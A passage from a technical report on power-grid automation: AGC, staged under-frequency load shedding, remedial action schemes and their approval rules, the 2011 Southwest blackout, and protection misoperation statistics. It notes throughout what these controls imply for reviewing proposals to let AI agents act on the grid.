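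Control-room software therefore normally suspends AGC, or alerts an operator to suspend it, when important readings are missing, frozen or implausible. NERC's standard *Balancing Authority Control* sets minimum requirements for how often the data used to calculate ACE must arrive and how accurate and reliably available they must be. Even good readings are taken at slightly different times, because the system collects them in sequence.

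Accurate data can also mislead the program if the grid has split. Take an area that was exporting 500 MW when every line to its neighbours tripped. It now has 500 MW too much generation, and its frequency has risen by 0.3 Hz. With the schedule unchanged and the same bias, the formula gives

ACE = (0 − 500) − 10 × (−100) × 0.3 = −500 + 300 = −200 MW

AGC would order 200 MW more generation on an island that already has a surplus. The formula is correct only while the area belongs to a larger grid and the schedule is still possible. A person has to recognise the split, suspend AGC or switch it to frequency control, and cancel the old schedule. Governors continue to work because they need only the local frequency.

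A reviewer should ask that a proposal for an AI agent state the equivalent conditions: which missing or contradictory data stop the agent, what the equipment does after it stops, and who takes over. A separate check that removes the agent's permission to act is a stronger safeguard than relying on the agent to notice bad data, because the agent may be using that data to judge whether anything is wrong.

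### Stages of load shedding

If generators and batteries cannot stop a fall in frequency, under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers as a last resort. *NERC Recommends Approaches for Underfrequency Load Shedding Programs*, a summary of NERC guidance by the consultancy TRC Companies, explains that planners set the thresholds below the dip they expect from the largest single failure. The thresholds must also be high enough for shedding to work before power stations disconnect to protect themselves. British rules have long required generators to be able to run between 47 and 52 Hz, a requirement that National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, linked to the load-shedding plan.

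Shedding happens in stages so that a modest shortage does not black out half the country. In the British scheme, LFDD, each stage has a threshold and a share of demand:

| Frequency | England and Wales | Running total, England and Wales | Southern Scotland | Northern Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.8 Hz | 5% | 5% | – | – |
| 48.75 Hz | 5% | 10% | – | – |
| 48.7 Hz | 10% | 20% | – | – |
| 48.6 Hz | 7.5% | 27.5% | – | 10% |
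| 48.5 Hz | 7.5% | 35% | 10% | – |
| 48.4 Hz | 7.5% | 42.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 48.2 Hz | 7.5% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 48.0 Hz | 5% | 55% | 10% | 10% |
| 47.8 Hz | 5% | 60% | – | – |

The shares refer to demand at the forecast annual peak, and the totals are minimums. The first threshold was already 48.8 Hz in National Grid ESO's *Review Of Grid Code Connection Condition Clause 6.3.3 Requirements* (2003) and has stayed the same for more than two decades.

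Each relay must operate within 150 milliseconds, and the whole process, including opening the breaker, should take less than 200 milliseconds where practicable. If frequency is falling at 0.125 Hz per second, it drops only 0.025 Hz in 200 milliseconds. At 1 Hz per second, it drops 0.2 Hz, passing from the first threshold to the fourth before the first customers are disconnected. Later stages may already be starting by then, so a very fast fall can lead to more shedding than the shortage required.

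A longer delay helps a relay ignore brief disturbances but lets frequency fall further. Rules differ on how long the delay should be. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2012), a standard for north-eastern North America, required at least 100 milliseconds in the eastern grid and 200 in Quebec. *Measures of the System Defence Plan*, part of the emergency rules that Britain inherited from the European Union, tells companies to avoid any intentional delay beyond the time the relay and breaker need. British relays also have a voltage lock-out, which blocks a trip when voltage is too low for a reliable frequency reading.

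British rules allow for some relay failures. They set minimum dependability at 96%, so on average no more than 4 in every 100 disconnection points should fail to act. If a stage has 100 points of 20 MW each, four failures reduce the load it disconnects from 2,000 MW to 1,920 MW. The loss stays small because there are many points and their failures are mostly unrelated. If an engineer copied one wrong setting to all of them, the entire stage could fail. Companies aim to test the relays every three years, or every five if operations require it.

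### The North American design test

The British Grid Code lists the load-shedding stages, while PRC-006, the continent-wide North American standard, sets a result that regional plans must achieve. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the current version of PRC-006, requires planners to identify parts of the grid that might separate into islands and simulate a generation shortage of up to 25% in each one, for example 30 GW of generation for 40 GW of demand. Frequency must stay within limits that vary with time, either for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

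Shedding too much load is also a failure, because it can push frequency above normal and make generators trip on high frequency instead of low. Voltage may also rise, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and fewer customers remain to absorb it. The standard therefore limits voltage relative to frequency and lets planners require automatic switching of capacitors, reactors and lines after shedding. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, when voltage was already too high, load shedding did not prevent the collapse.

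Planners must repeat the simulations at least every five years. If an island forms and frequency falls far enough to start shedding, they have one year to assess how the equipment and the plan performed. If they find a deficiency in the plan, they must reassess the design within two years of the event and write a corrective plan if the design fails the test.

These checks find problems, but not always quickly. WECC oversees grid reliability in the western United States and Canada. Its *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025) reports that simulated frequency fell below the 58 Hz limit in assessments from 2019, 2021 and 2023. In a summer case for the northern part of the region, relays covered only 25.6% of demand, while the two plans used there require 28% and 31.1%. Utilities had been checking their coverage at their own annual peak, which in the north usually comes in winter.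 Some simulated relays also took longer than the permitted 14 cycles (0.233 seconds).

Part of this shortfall may be an artifact of the simulation. When someone renames a load in the computer model, the load can lose its link to a relay, and the simulation software has difficulty handling an instantaneous 25% loss of generation. WECC therefore planned to correct the models first, then add relays, and raise the required percentages only if both measures failed.

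The western version of the standard also had a gap because its drafters inadvertently left out the provision for corrective plans, according to *Project WECC-0157 Notice of Ballot Pool Formation and Ballot* (Crane, 2026). *Notice of WECC-0157 Ballot Results* (Crane, 2026) reports that voters unanimously approved an amendment in April. Load shedding is a mature control with fixed rules, yet people took years to notice and repair these weaknesses. A reviewer should not assume that an agent's designers will find such gaps sooner just because the agent is new.

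### Which customers lose power

Network companies decide in advance which feeders (the circuits that supply groups of customers) belong to each stage. They need feeders that carry enough demand at the times when an emergency might occur. It also makes sense to spread the cuts geographically, so that they do not overload the remaining lines, and to avoid hospitals and other essential services. Avoiding essential services is difficult because a breaker disconnects everybody on its feeder. Even when NESO orders disconnections itself, the code protects only sites designated beforehand, and only at certain stages and where the network makes it technically possible.

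Distributed generation makes it harder to choose which feeders to disconnect. Suppose customers on a feeder use 10 MW and solar panels on the same feeder produce 4 MW, so the grid supplies the remaining 6 MW. Opening the breaker disconnects both the customers and the panels, which reduces the load on the grid by 6 MW instead of 10. If the panels were producing 12 MW, the feeder would be sending 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it would make the shortage worse.

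A stage that looks adequate at the winter evening peak may therefore provide much less relief at noon in summer. The British emergency rules require companies to take distributed generation into account when they install these relays, and a stage counts only if it disconnects net demand (demand minus local generation). The NESO specification for the relays includes an interlock that can prevent a trip when power is flowing from the feeder back into the grid. This avoids a harmful disconnection, but the stage still loses that feeder's contribution, so planners need other feeders to replace it.

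An AI agent could help here without controlling any breaker, by comparing recent power flows with the planned stages and reporting feeders that had started to export. Engineers could check each report against meter readings before changing a setting. Letting the agent choose which feeders to disconnect during an emergency would be a much larger permission, since existing relays are not allowed to choose between districts.

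### Routine corrections and emergency cuts

AGC and load shedding both act without approval for each action, but their safeguards are very different. An AGC program that runs every four seconds calculates ACE 21,600 times a day. Most of its orders are small, and it can reverse an order at the next calculation. Operators can compare its performance over thousands of ordinary hours, and if it stops, governors and people can keep the grid running for a time.

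Load shedding acts rarely and affects many people at once. In August 2019 it cut off more than a million British customers, according to Ofgem, and the system recovered within 45 minutes. Because such events are rare, engineers have little operating experience to learn from and depend on simulations and artificial test signals. If shedding fails, no further automatic layer is designed to rescue the whole grid. Its authority is acceptable largely because the alternative may be a total blackout, and because people have already decided when it acts and which customers it cuts off.

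If an agent adjusted only a few generators within tight limits, a single mistake could do about as much harm as a mistake by AGC. AGC's record would not show that the agent is reliable, because AGC uses a formula that produces one number from a short list of inputs, and engineers can work through it by hand. Letting an agent disconnect customers would require much stronger evidence of its reliability, and months of good performance at routine balancing would provide very little of that evidence.

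Relays may disconnect customers automatically, but British network companies must wait for NESO's instruction to reconnect them, because restoring demand too early could pull frequency down again. From 31 December 2026, the companies must also be able to block and re-enable their low-frequency relays remotely when NESO instructs them to during restoration after a blackout. Frequency can swing widely in small, newly restarted sections of the grid, and an automatic trip could interrupt the restart. An agent with access to that remote control could disable load shedding across a network company's area without opening any breakers.

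## How remedial action schemes are designed and approved

A remedial action scheme (RAS) is the existing grid control most like an AI agent with permission to act. It collects measurements from places that may be hundreds of kilometres apart, chooses an action based on grid conditions and carries it out on equipment far from the original problem. A relay usually disconnects the equipment it protects, whereas a RAS may shut down a healthy power station because a line in another state has failed.

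Companies accept this because a RAS lets them send more power over the lines they already have. The Pacific AC Intertie, for example, is a group of 500-kilovolt lines between the Pacific Northwest and California. If one of them fails under heavy load, power shifts to weaker lines further east and can overload them. Operators could prevent this by always keeping the flow low, but they use a RAS instead. Dagle and Schoenwald describe how, if a line fails while power is flowing south, the RAS cuts output at hydroelectric stations in the Northwest and switches off water pumps on the California aqueduct. Reducing both supply and demand lowers the flow without leaving the grid short of power. The RAS can also connect a 1,400 MW resistor for up to three seconds to absorb energy from the northern generators before they speed up too much.

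### From arming to action

Suppose a power station supplies a distant city over two parallel lines that carry 1,000 MW each. If one line fails, the full 2,000 MW shifts to the other, which can carry only 1,300 MW before the station's generators fall out of step with the rest of the grid. A RAS must therefore remove 700 MW of generation at once. Without the scheme, the operator would have to limit the station to 1,300 MW at all times in case a line failed.

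Arming makes the scheme ready to act. The scheme does not need to be armed when the two lines carry less than 1,300 MW between them, and at 1,600 MW it needs to remove only 300 MW. If the flow fell to 1,400 MW and the scheme stayed armed to remove 700 MW, a line failure would make it remove 600 MW more than necessary. Operators arm some schemes by hand, while software arms others based on measured power flows.

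The scheme then has to detect that a line has failed. A contact on the circuit breaker shows whether the breaker is open, but the contact can stick. Very low current also suggests that a line is out of service, even if the breaker has opened only at the far end. Designers can require both signs before the scheme acts. This makes a false detection less likely, but a fault in either sensor can stop the scheme from working.

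The logic links each detected condition to an action. In this case it needs only a short table of which generators to trip for each line and arming level. Engineers have built such logic from a few wired relay contacts, from programmable industrial controllers and even from personal computers.

Communication links carry measurements to the scheme's logic and commands to the power station. NERC advises that noise or a lost link should not cause the scheme to act, so without a duplicate link, the scheme does not act when a link breaks. The equipment should also alert the control room when a link fails. NERC prefers owners to run their own links and considers public telephone networks generally undesirable.

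Finally, breakers disconnect the chosen generators. Generators come in fixed sizes, which affects how designers guard against failures. If each breaker removes a 350 MW unit, the main options are:

| Design | A line fails and everything works | A line fails and one unit does not trip | The scheme fires by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip two units | Remaining line carries 1,300 MW | Remaining line carries 1,650 MW and the station falls out of step | Grid loses 700 MW |
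| Trip three units | Remaining line carries 950 MW | Remaining line carries 1,300 MW | Grid loses 1,050 MW |
| Trip two units, with duplicate equipment for each | Remaining line carries 1,300 MW | The duplicate trips the unit, so the line carries 1,300 MW | Grid loses 700 MW, and more devices could cause this |

Tripping a third unit protects against a failure to act but makes a mistaken action 50% larger. The grid must survive the loss of all three units when both lines are healthy and nothing else is wrong. This loss is more serious on a small grid, where frequency falls further.

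Real schemes can have far more cases. A scheme that monitors ten lines has ten possible single failures and 45 possible pairs. With four arming levels, that makes 220 combinations, and engineers must choose a response for each. Dagle and Schoenwald consider this complexity a weakness of traditional schemes, because studies cannot account for every uncertainty in future conditions. They suggest research into schemes that measure the growing stress between two regions directly and cut generation or demand in proportion. Such a scheme would not need to identify which lines had failed, though it would still follow a fixed formula.

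### Approval before service

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) contains the text of PRC-012-2, the North American standard for approving and maintaining these schemes. An owner must submit its plans to the area's reliability coordinator before putting a new scheme into service, changing how an existing scheme functions, or retiring one. If the scheme crosses into another coordinator's area, both coordinators must review it.

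For a new scheme, the owner submits maps and drawings, the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes and a summary of the studies behind it. The submission also describes the detection equipment, communication links, logic, settings and test procedure. The owner must show what happens if a component fails, and that the scheme does not interact badly with other schemes or protection systems. If a relay serves two functions, such as protecting a line and supplying data to the scheme, the owner must show that maintenance on one function does not compromise the other.

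NERC gives the review to the reliability coordinator because the coordinator has the widest view of the region and is less likely than the owner or local planners to have a business interest in the scheme. The coordinator can ask other organisations for help but makes the final decision. It has four full calendar months to respond, unless it and the owner agree on a different schedule. The scheme cannot enter service until the owner has resolved every reliability problem the coordinator identified.

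A change to a scheme needs a new review if it affects the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes or the amount of duplicate equipment. New hardware needs a review if it does more than the old, and new logic needs one unless it only corrects an existing error. If nothing else changes, the owner may adjust a threshold without a review, for example by lowering the flow at which the scheme arms from 500 MW to 450 MW. Skipping the review saves work, but a badly chosen threshold can do as much damage as bad logic.

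### Testing for failure and mistaken action

PRC-012-2 has separate tests for dependability and security. In the dependability test, planners assume that one of the scheme's components fails when the scheme should act. The grid must still meet the performance requirements for the event the scheme was built to handle. In the example, if the rules require the station to stay in step after losing one line, a single failed relay must not prevent that.

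Owners can pass this test without duplicating all the equipment. They may arm more generation than they need, as in the three-unit design, or provide another automatic action as backup. They may also rely on operators if there is enough time before equipment exceeds its permitted loading. Operators would be too slow in the example, because the generators would quickly fall out of step. A scheme built only for an extreme event may need no duplicate equipment, because the planning standard sets no performance requirements for such events.

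The security test covers mistaken action. If a malfunction in any single component could make the scheme fire, planners must check that the grid would withstand the result:

- The grid remains stable.
- No cascade starts, meaning that the disturbance does not set off a chain of further failures.
- No equipment exceeds its rating.
- Voltages stay within their limits after the event.
- Brief voltage swings stay within acceptable limits.

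In the two-line case, planners would test a mistaken operation by simulating a sudden loss of 700 MW with both lines in service. An owner can instead design the scheme so that no single malfunction can trigger it, for example by requiring two of three devices to agree. The scheme then passes even if a mistaken operation would be disastrous. This leaves a gap, because all three devices can share one wrong setting. The coordinator also reviews the logic and settings, but a person has to notice the mistake.

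### Checks after approval

PRC-012-2 requires further checks for as long as a scheme stays in service. A planning coordinator, the body that coordinates long-term plans for the grid in its area, repeats the simulations, and the owner tests the equipment:

| Task | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluate the scheme on the current grid | Planning coordinator | At least every 5 full calendar years |
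| Test the whole scheme's function | Owner | At least every 6 full calendar years, or 12 for a limited-impact scheme |
| Analyse each operation, or failure to operate when expected | Owner | Within 120 days, or on an agreed schedule |
| Submit a corrective plan for any deficiency | Owner | Within 6 full calendar months of notice or discovery |
| Update the regional database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least every 12 full calendar months |

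Re-evaluation matters because the grid can change while the scheme stays the same. If demand grows on a circuit that a scheme disconnects, a mistaken operation will cut off more load than it would have when the coordinator approved the scheme. The planner also checks whether the scheme still solves the original problem and whether it conflicts with newer controls.

For a functional test, technicians feed known conditions into the scheme and check that it takes the right action in time. They may test it in segments if operating all of it at once is impractical. A correct operation during a real event also counts as a test of the segments that took part. Some regions previously tested schemes more often, in some cases every year. NERC acknowledges that longer intervals raise the risk of an undiscovered fault and describes the new limits as a balance between that risk and the cost of testing.

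Each time a scheme operates, its owner must determine whether conditions justified the operation, whether the scheme followed its design, whether it solved the problem and whether it had harmful side effects. These are separate questions because a scheme can follow its design exactly and still harm the grid. If the owner finds a deficiency, it must write a corrective plan and carry it out, though the standard sets no general deadline for finishing the repair. Operators may have to restrict power flows until the repair is finished.

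A limited-impact scheme is one that cannot cause or contribute to a cascade, uncontrolled separation, instability, voltage collapse or unacceptable oscillations on the main grid, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act. An example is one that disconnects customers to relieve a single overloaded line, if studies show that any harm would stay local. These schemes are exempt from both single-component tests, but they still need approval before they enter service, and the planner must confirm every five years that their impact remains limited.

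### The Arizona–Southern California outage of 2011

On 8 September 2011, a blackout cut power to about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and Baja California, Mexico. A joint report by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC describes how two little-studied schemes worsened the cascading outages (FERC and NERC, 2012).

The 2011 Southwest blackout started when a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment, and a 500-kilovolt line carrying about 1,400 MW towards California tripped. Most of that power shifted to five lines that entered San Diego's network from the north, beside the San Onofre nuclear power station. The rest flowed through smaller networks to the east, including that of the Imperial Irrigation District, a local utility. The district's transformers overloaded and began to trip.

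A separation scheme at San Onofre monitored the five northern lines. Engineers had set it to disconnect all of them if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. The inquiry reconstructed how the current reached that level:

| Time | Event | Combined current afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500-kilovolt line trips | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | Two Imperial transformers start to trip, less than a second apart | About 6,600 amps |
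| 15:32:10 | A third Imperial transformer trips | Up to 7,800 amps, then about 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Several more transformers and a small power station trip | About 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | Another line trips, leaving southern Imperial connected only through San Diego's network | About 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation | About 9,500 amps |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme trips the S Line | About 8,700 amps |
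| 15:38:21 | The separation scheme disconnects all five lines | None |

The S Line was a 230-kilovolt connection between the Imperial and San Diego networks. Its scheme was meant to keep a transformer at Imperial's El Centro substation from overloading. When more than 269 MW flowed north towards Imperial, the scheme tripped generators in Mexico that fed the line. If the flow still exceeded 289 MW, it tripped the line itself.

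That afternoon San Diego depended on the same generators. When the scheme tripped them, San Diego drew replacement power through the five northern lines. The added 1,100 amps is about 440 megavolt-amperes at 230 kilovolts, so those lines replaced nearly all the lost output. The El Centro transformer was then at only 38% of its normal rating, and its own overload relay would not have tripped it below 178%.

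After the separation scheme acted, San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area of Arizona formed an island with too little generation. Load shedding disconnected up to 75% of San Diego's demand within 1.3 seconds, but generators were also tripping, and the island collapsed in less than 20 seconds. Both San Onofre reactors were still connected to the grid on the northern side, but they also shut down because their turbine controls reacted to a brief acceleration.

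A third scheme, at Blythe near the Arizona border, tripped a 128 MW generator to protect another line. The inquiry found that this did not add to the load on the five lines.

The inquiry used simulations to test how much the schemes had mattered. If the S Line scheme had tripped the line but left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps. Imperial's network would still have collapsed, but San Diego would probably have kept its power. If the S Line scheme had done nothing, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amps and the separation scheme would still have acted. The S Line scheme's main error was therefore to trip the generators before the line. Disabling the separation scheme would also have kept San Diego supplied, with minor overloads near San Onofre.

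### Lack of study and coordination

The S Line scheme followed its settings, but the Imperial Irrigation District had given those settings to San Diego Gas & Electric without studying how they fitted with Imperial's transformer protection. San Diego Gas & Electric had checked them only against its own equipment. The scheme may also have been obsolete. Imperial had since added another transformer at El Centro, and changes elsewhere had dealt with the other problem the scheme was installed to address. Nobody had caught this in a periodic review, because WECC classed the scheme as local and did not require such reviews for local schemes.

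Southern California Edison, which owned the separation scheme, classed it as a safety net, a last resort for extreme events. The company believed safety nets did not require a study and never submitted the scheme to WECC's review committee. No organisation was watching the 8,000-amp limit in real time. Staff at the California system operator were trying to bring the five lines back below their normal limit and believed they had 30 minutes to do it. San Diego Gas & Electric estimated it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers within two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to.

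The inquiry also simulated the separation scheme operating by mistake on an otherwise normal day. It found that this could have blacked out San Diego and Baja California whenever San Diego's demand exceeded about 3,500 MW, which happened for 851 hours in 2010, roughly 10% of the year. The inquiry recommended that the companies check this risk promptly and consider switching the scheme off in the meantime. Under PRC-012-2, a scheme with this effect would fail the security test if one faulty component could trigger it.

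### Changes to the rules

WECC changed its definition of RAS on 1 October 2011, about three weeks after the blackout, to include safety nets and local schemes. The joint inquiry's 27 recommendations covered planning, monitoring and protection as well as RAS. According to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, the head of NERC also wrote to WECC in July 2012 about eight wider concerns.

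The continent-wide rules took much longer, and the blackout was not the only reason for them. Henneberg and Erwin explain in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC had earlier described NERC's original review standards as "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable. The version history in PRC-012-2 dates this objection to 2007, four years before the blackout. FERC approved some rules for scheme owners at that time, but not the review procedure.

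In *Order No. 837* (2017), FERC approved PRC-012-2, which replaced the older set of standards with what FERC describes as a continent-wide review programme. NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* allowed 36 months of preparation, and the standard took effect on 1 January 2021, more than nine years after the blackout. Existing schemes then had to receive their first evaluation within five full calendar years. NERC's board had also adopted separate standards on coordinating protection and on training staff to understand RAS.

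The new standard closes several gaps that the inquiry found. An owner can no longer avoid review by calling a scheme a safety net, and a planner must check every scheme, including limited-impact ones, for harmful interactions. The interaction check matters most for a case like the S Line, where the scheme acted and no component malfunctioned, so the two single-component tests might not have exposed the problem.

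If WECC has reviewed an existing scheme and classed it as local, the standard initially accepts it as limited-impact. WECC's criteria for the local class, as the standard reproduces them, consider only what happens if a scheme fails to operate. The S Line scheme, which WECC had classed as local, caused damage by operating. The five-year evaluation should correct a wrong classification, but only if the planner simulates the right conditions. Before the 2011 blackout, planners had mostly assumed that nearly all generators would be running at times of high demand. On the day of the blackout, the temperature in Imperial's area reached 46°C while more than 600 MW of generation in Baja California was out for maintenance.

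## How often protection acts wrongly, and how that is counted

Owners of remedial action schemes must explain every operation, and another NERC standard, PRC-004, requires something similar of owners of ordinary protection. In 2024, North American companies classed about 1 in 18 protection operations as misoperations. That figure measures something much narrower than the error rate an AI agent would have to match.

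### From an open breaker to a corrective plan

NERC's definition of a misoperation covers protection that fails to trip, trips too slowly or trips needlessly, whether or not there was a fault at the time. The definition applies to all the protection on a piece of equipment as a whole, so if one of a line's two relays has failed but the other clears a fault on time, nobody records a misoperation. Trips that staff cause while testing or repairing equipment on site don't count either.

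Under PRC-004, a company whose protection opens a breaker has 120 days to determine whether the protection misoperated. The same deadline applies if an operator had to open the breaker by hand because the protection failed. When several companies own parts of the protection, the breaker's owner must notify the others. A company that finds a misoperation but not its cause must keep investigating, taking at least one investigative action every two full calendar quarters, until it finds the cause or formally declares that it cannot.

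Once it knows the cause, the company has 60 days to write a corrective plan or explain why it can do nothing useful. It must also consider whether the same problem exists at its other sites. This check matters most for common-cause failure, because a wrong setting in one substation may be repeated in fifty others. The company sets its own timetable for the repairs and must then carry them out.

Companies also report data on their own misoperations to NERC every quarter. ReliabilityFirst, the regional body for much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic area, has protection engineers from its member companies review these submissions. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) reports that the reviews have improved performance, but that companies often choose not to correct an entry or forget to update it after finding the cause.

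### The counts for 2020 to 2024

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives these totals for the whole continent; the rates follow from them:

| Year | Protection operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

NERC found the 2024 improvement in the misoperation rate statistically significant. Misoperations fell by 33 from the year before, while operations rose by almost 1,500. If the number of operations had stayed at its 2023 level, the 1,085 misoperations in 2024 would have given a rate of 6.1%. More than two thirds of the drop in the rate since 2023 came from protection operating more often.

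NERC released the next edition, which covers 2025, in June 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). That edition is the one to check for a current continental rate. Regional figures for 2025 vary. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter, or 4.3%. *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* (Bernhagen) projected a 2025 rate for the Midwest similar to the previous year's, which was nearly 6% and the lowest in six years. The rate in Texas rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

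### What the percentage leaves out

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection operated. It excludes the far more frequent occasions when a relay checked its measurements and correctly did nothing. A digital relay that runs its calculation four times per cycle on a 60 Hz grid runs it about 7.6 billion times a year, and it may not trip at all in most years.

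An AI agent that examines the grid once a minute and decides each time whether to act makes 525,600 decisions a year. If 5.6% of them were wrong, the agent would make more than 29,000 mistakes a year, about 27 times as many as all the protection systems in North America made in 2024. A developer therefore can't show that an agent is about as reliable as a relay just by reporting that it is right 95% of the time.

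Dividing by the relay's calculations would mislead in the other direction. Nearly all of them are trivial, since the current is far from the setting, and each one closely resembles the one before. An error rate of one in many billions would be a poor guide to how the relay behaves during a fault. Dividing by the amount of equipment is more useful. NERC counted 30,014 circuits and 5,832 transformers above 100 kilovolts in 2024, so there were about three misoperations a year for every hundred of them. This figure is rough because some misoperations involved generators and other equipment.

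Dividing by total operations also means that mild weather can make protection look worse. A utility might have 1,000 operations in a stormy year, with 30 misoperations during faults and 30 when there was no fault, for a rate of 6%. If the next year brings half as many faults, operations fall to about 500 and misoperations during faults to 15. The other 30 still happen, because bad wiring and failing components don't depend on lightning. The rate rises to about 9%, although the equipment is no worse and there are 15 fewer misoperations.

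ReliabilityFirst sees this pattern within each year, with higher rates in the first and last quarters, when protection operates less often. For the last quarter, it points to fewer outages from lightning and vegetation.

Something similar happened in the north-eastern region in 2024, but weather explains only part of it. Misoperations there rose from 145 to 191 while operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559, so the rate rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. If the number of operations had not changed, the rate would have been 10.9%. NERC thinks better conditions, tree-cutting and investment probably reduced the number of operations, and all of these are good for the grid. It attributes part of the increase in misoperations to flooding, more errors at power stations and equipment that misoperated again before its owner had finished repairing it. One company had also changed its reporting criteria.

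The rise in Texas is harder to interpret. *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* (Penney and Newnam, 2026) attributes that year's better transmission outage figures partly to fewer severe storms, so a drop in total protection operations, the denominator of the misoperation rate, may have contributed to the rise. It also describes misoperation rates as improving, although its own table shows the increase. A reviewer should ask for the counts of both misoperations and total operations before drawing conclusions from any such percentage.

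Misoperation rates are hard to interpret when protection seldom operates, even within one region. In ReliabilityFirst's area, 138-kilovolt equipment has the most misoperations but one of the lowest rates, between 4.4% and 9.7% over five years. At 500 and 765 kilovolts the rate has ranged from about 12% to around 30%, because protection on those lines seldom operates. ReliabilityFirst is not very concerned about this because there are few misoperations. That is a reasonable way to decide where engineers should spend their time, but losing a 765-kilovolt line usually matters more than losing a 138-kilovolt one.

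### Needless trips and failures to trip

A single rate also combines failures to trip (failures of dependability) with needless trips (failures of security), which have different consequences. A needless trip disconnects a healthy piece of equipment, a loss operators routinely plan for. When protection fails to trip, the fault continues until backup protection clears it, which can damage equipment and disconnect a wider area.

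Failures to trip are also harder to count than needless trips, which reveal a relay's defect immediately. A relay that can no longer trip may look healthy for years, until a fault occurs or a technician tests it. In a year with few faults, such defects have fewer chances to appear in the record.

To reflect these differences, NERC and the regional bodies give each misoperation an impact score from about 0.3 to 1.0, based on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of misoperation. An unknown cause raises the score because the problem is more likely to recur. A 2024 case in ReliabilityFirst's area scored 0.94. Protection failed to trip a generator connected at 345 kilovolts during a fault because someone had left the equipment in the wrong condition after working on it. The failure could have damaged the generator. Across the continent, misoperations have become somewhat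 less common, but their median impact score has barely changed in five years.

Misoperations are much more prominent in the grid's larger disturbances. NERC received reports of 60 transmission-related events in 2024 that met its criteria for analysis, and 34 of them (57%) involved misoperations. In 2023, it was 46 out of 70. Misoperations didn't necessarily cause all of those events. The sample also favours cases in which something went wrong beyond the initial fault, because a lightning strike that the nearest breaker clears properly rarely becomes a reportable event. But a 5.6% misoperation rate is still a concern, because misoperations tend to turn an ordinary fault into a larger disturbance.

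### Mistakes that people leave in the equipment

NERC attributes 43% of the misoperations in 2024 to human performance:

| Cause | Share of all misoperations |
|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 26% |
| Errors left behind after work on the equipment | 9% |
| Design errors | 4% |
| Logic errors | 4% |

The remainder includes failed relays, faulty communication links, problems with instrument transformers or batteries, and cases that nobody could explain. Proportions vary by region. In ReliabilityFirst's area, equipment caused 44% of misoperations between 2020 and 2024 and people caused 39%. Relay failures were the largest single category. The other 17% had unknown causes or did not fit a category. ReliabilityFirst considers the unknown cases especially likely to recur because nobody has fixed the underlying problem. In Texas, unknown causes alone accounted for 17% of misoperations in 2025.

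When protection acts wrongly, the relay has often followed its settings correctly, but the settings were wrong. An engineer may have miscalculated them or used a computer model that no longer matched the network. These errors can go unnoticed for years and then take effect within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

Wrong settings are the largest human cause of misoperations, which is a reason to use an AI agent to check settings. The agent's work would also need close checking, because a setting it got wrong would stay hidden in the same way. In its reviews of human error, Texas RE repeatedly finds a lack of adequate procedures for catching mistakes. A company with that weakness could add an agent and produce more settings without getting better at spotting the bad ones.

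Better procedures may reduce misoperations caused by human error. In the south-eastern region, a group of protection engineers began dividing human errors into finer categories and comparing how companies produce their relay settings. Misoperations from human error fell by 34% there in 2024, the largest fall in any region, though NERC says it is too soon to link the fall to the group's work.

### Maintenance and commissioning tests

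A separate standard, PRC-005, requires owners to maintain protection equipment on a schedule. They must generally test a relay at least every six years, or every twelve if it is a digital relay that monitors its own condition and raises an alarm if it fails. Some battery checks are due every four months. Owners may set longer intervals for a group of similar components if their records show that few fail.

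Maintenance mainly finds equipment that has broken or drifted since the last test. If a technician injects a test current and the relay trips at its setting of 2,000 amperes, the test confirms that the relay follows that setting. If the correct setting was 3,000 amperes, the relay can pass every test until it trips the line under a heavy load.

Engineers can catch more of these problems by running commissioning tests before new or altered equipment enters service. They can compare the settings with the approved design, check the wiring, and operate the whole chain from instrument transformer to breaker. Commissioning can also introduce errors. ReliabilityFirst lists test switches left open, wires on the wrong terminals, and settings loaded into the wrong relay. Regulators reviewed companies' commissioning programs in 2021, and ReliabilityFirst is still promoting the findings.

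Protection on capacitor banks kept misoperating at several companies in ReliabilityFirst's area. An investigation found four causes: relays whose design did not suit ungrounded banks, incorrect wiring, wrong overvoltage settings, and protection designs that ignored how operators switched equipment at the substation. Testing each relay separately against its settings would have missed at least the last of these.

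Companies do not always meet the requirements. ReliabilityFirst's *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026) lists PRC-005 and five other protection and control standards among its enforcement priorities, citing inadequate validation, poor coordination and equipment that owners had misclassified. Operators under pressure to restore a line may also re-energise it before anyone has worked out why it tripped, and it then trips needlessly again. ReliabilityFirst recommends getting permission to keep equipment out of service long enough to troubleshoot it properly.

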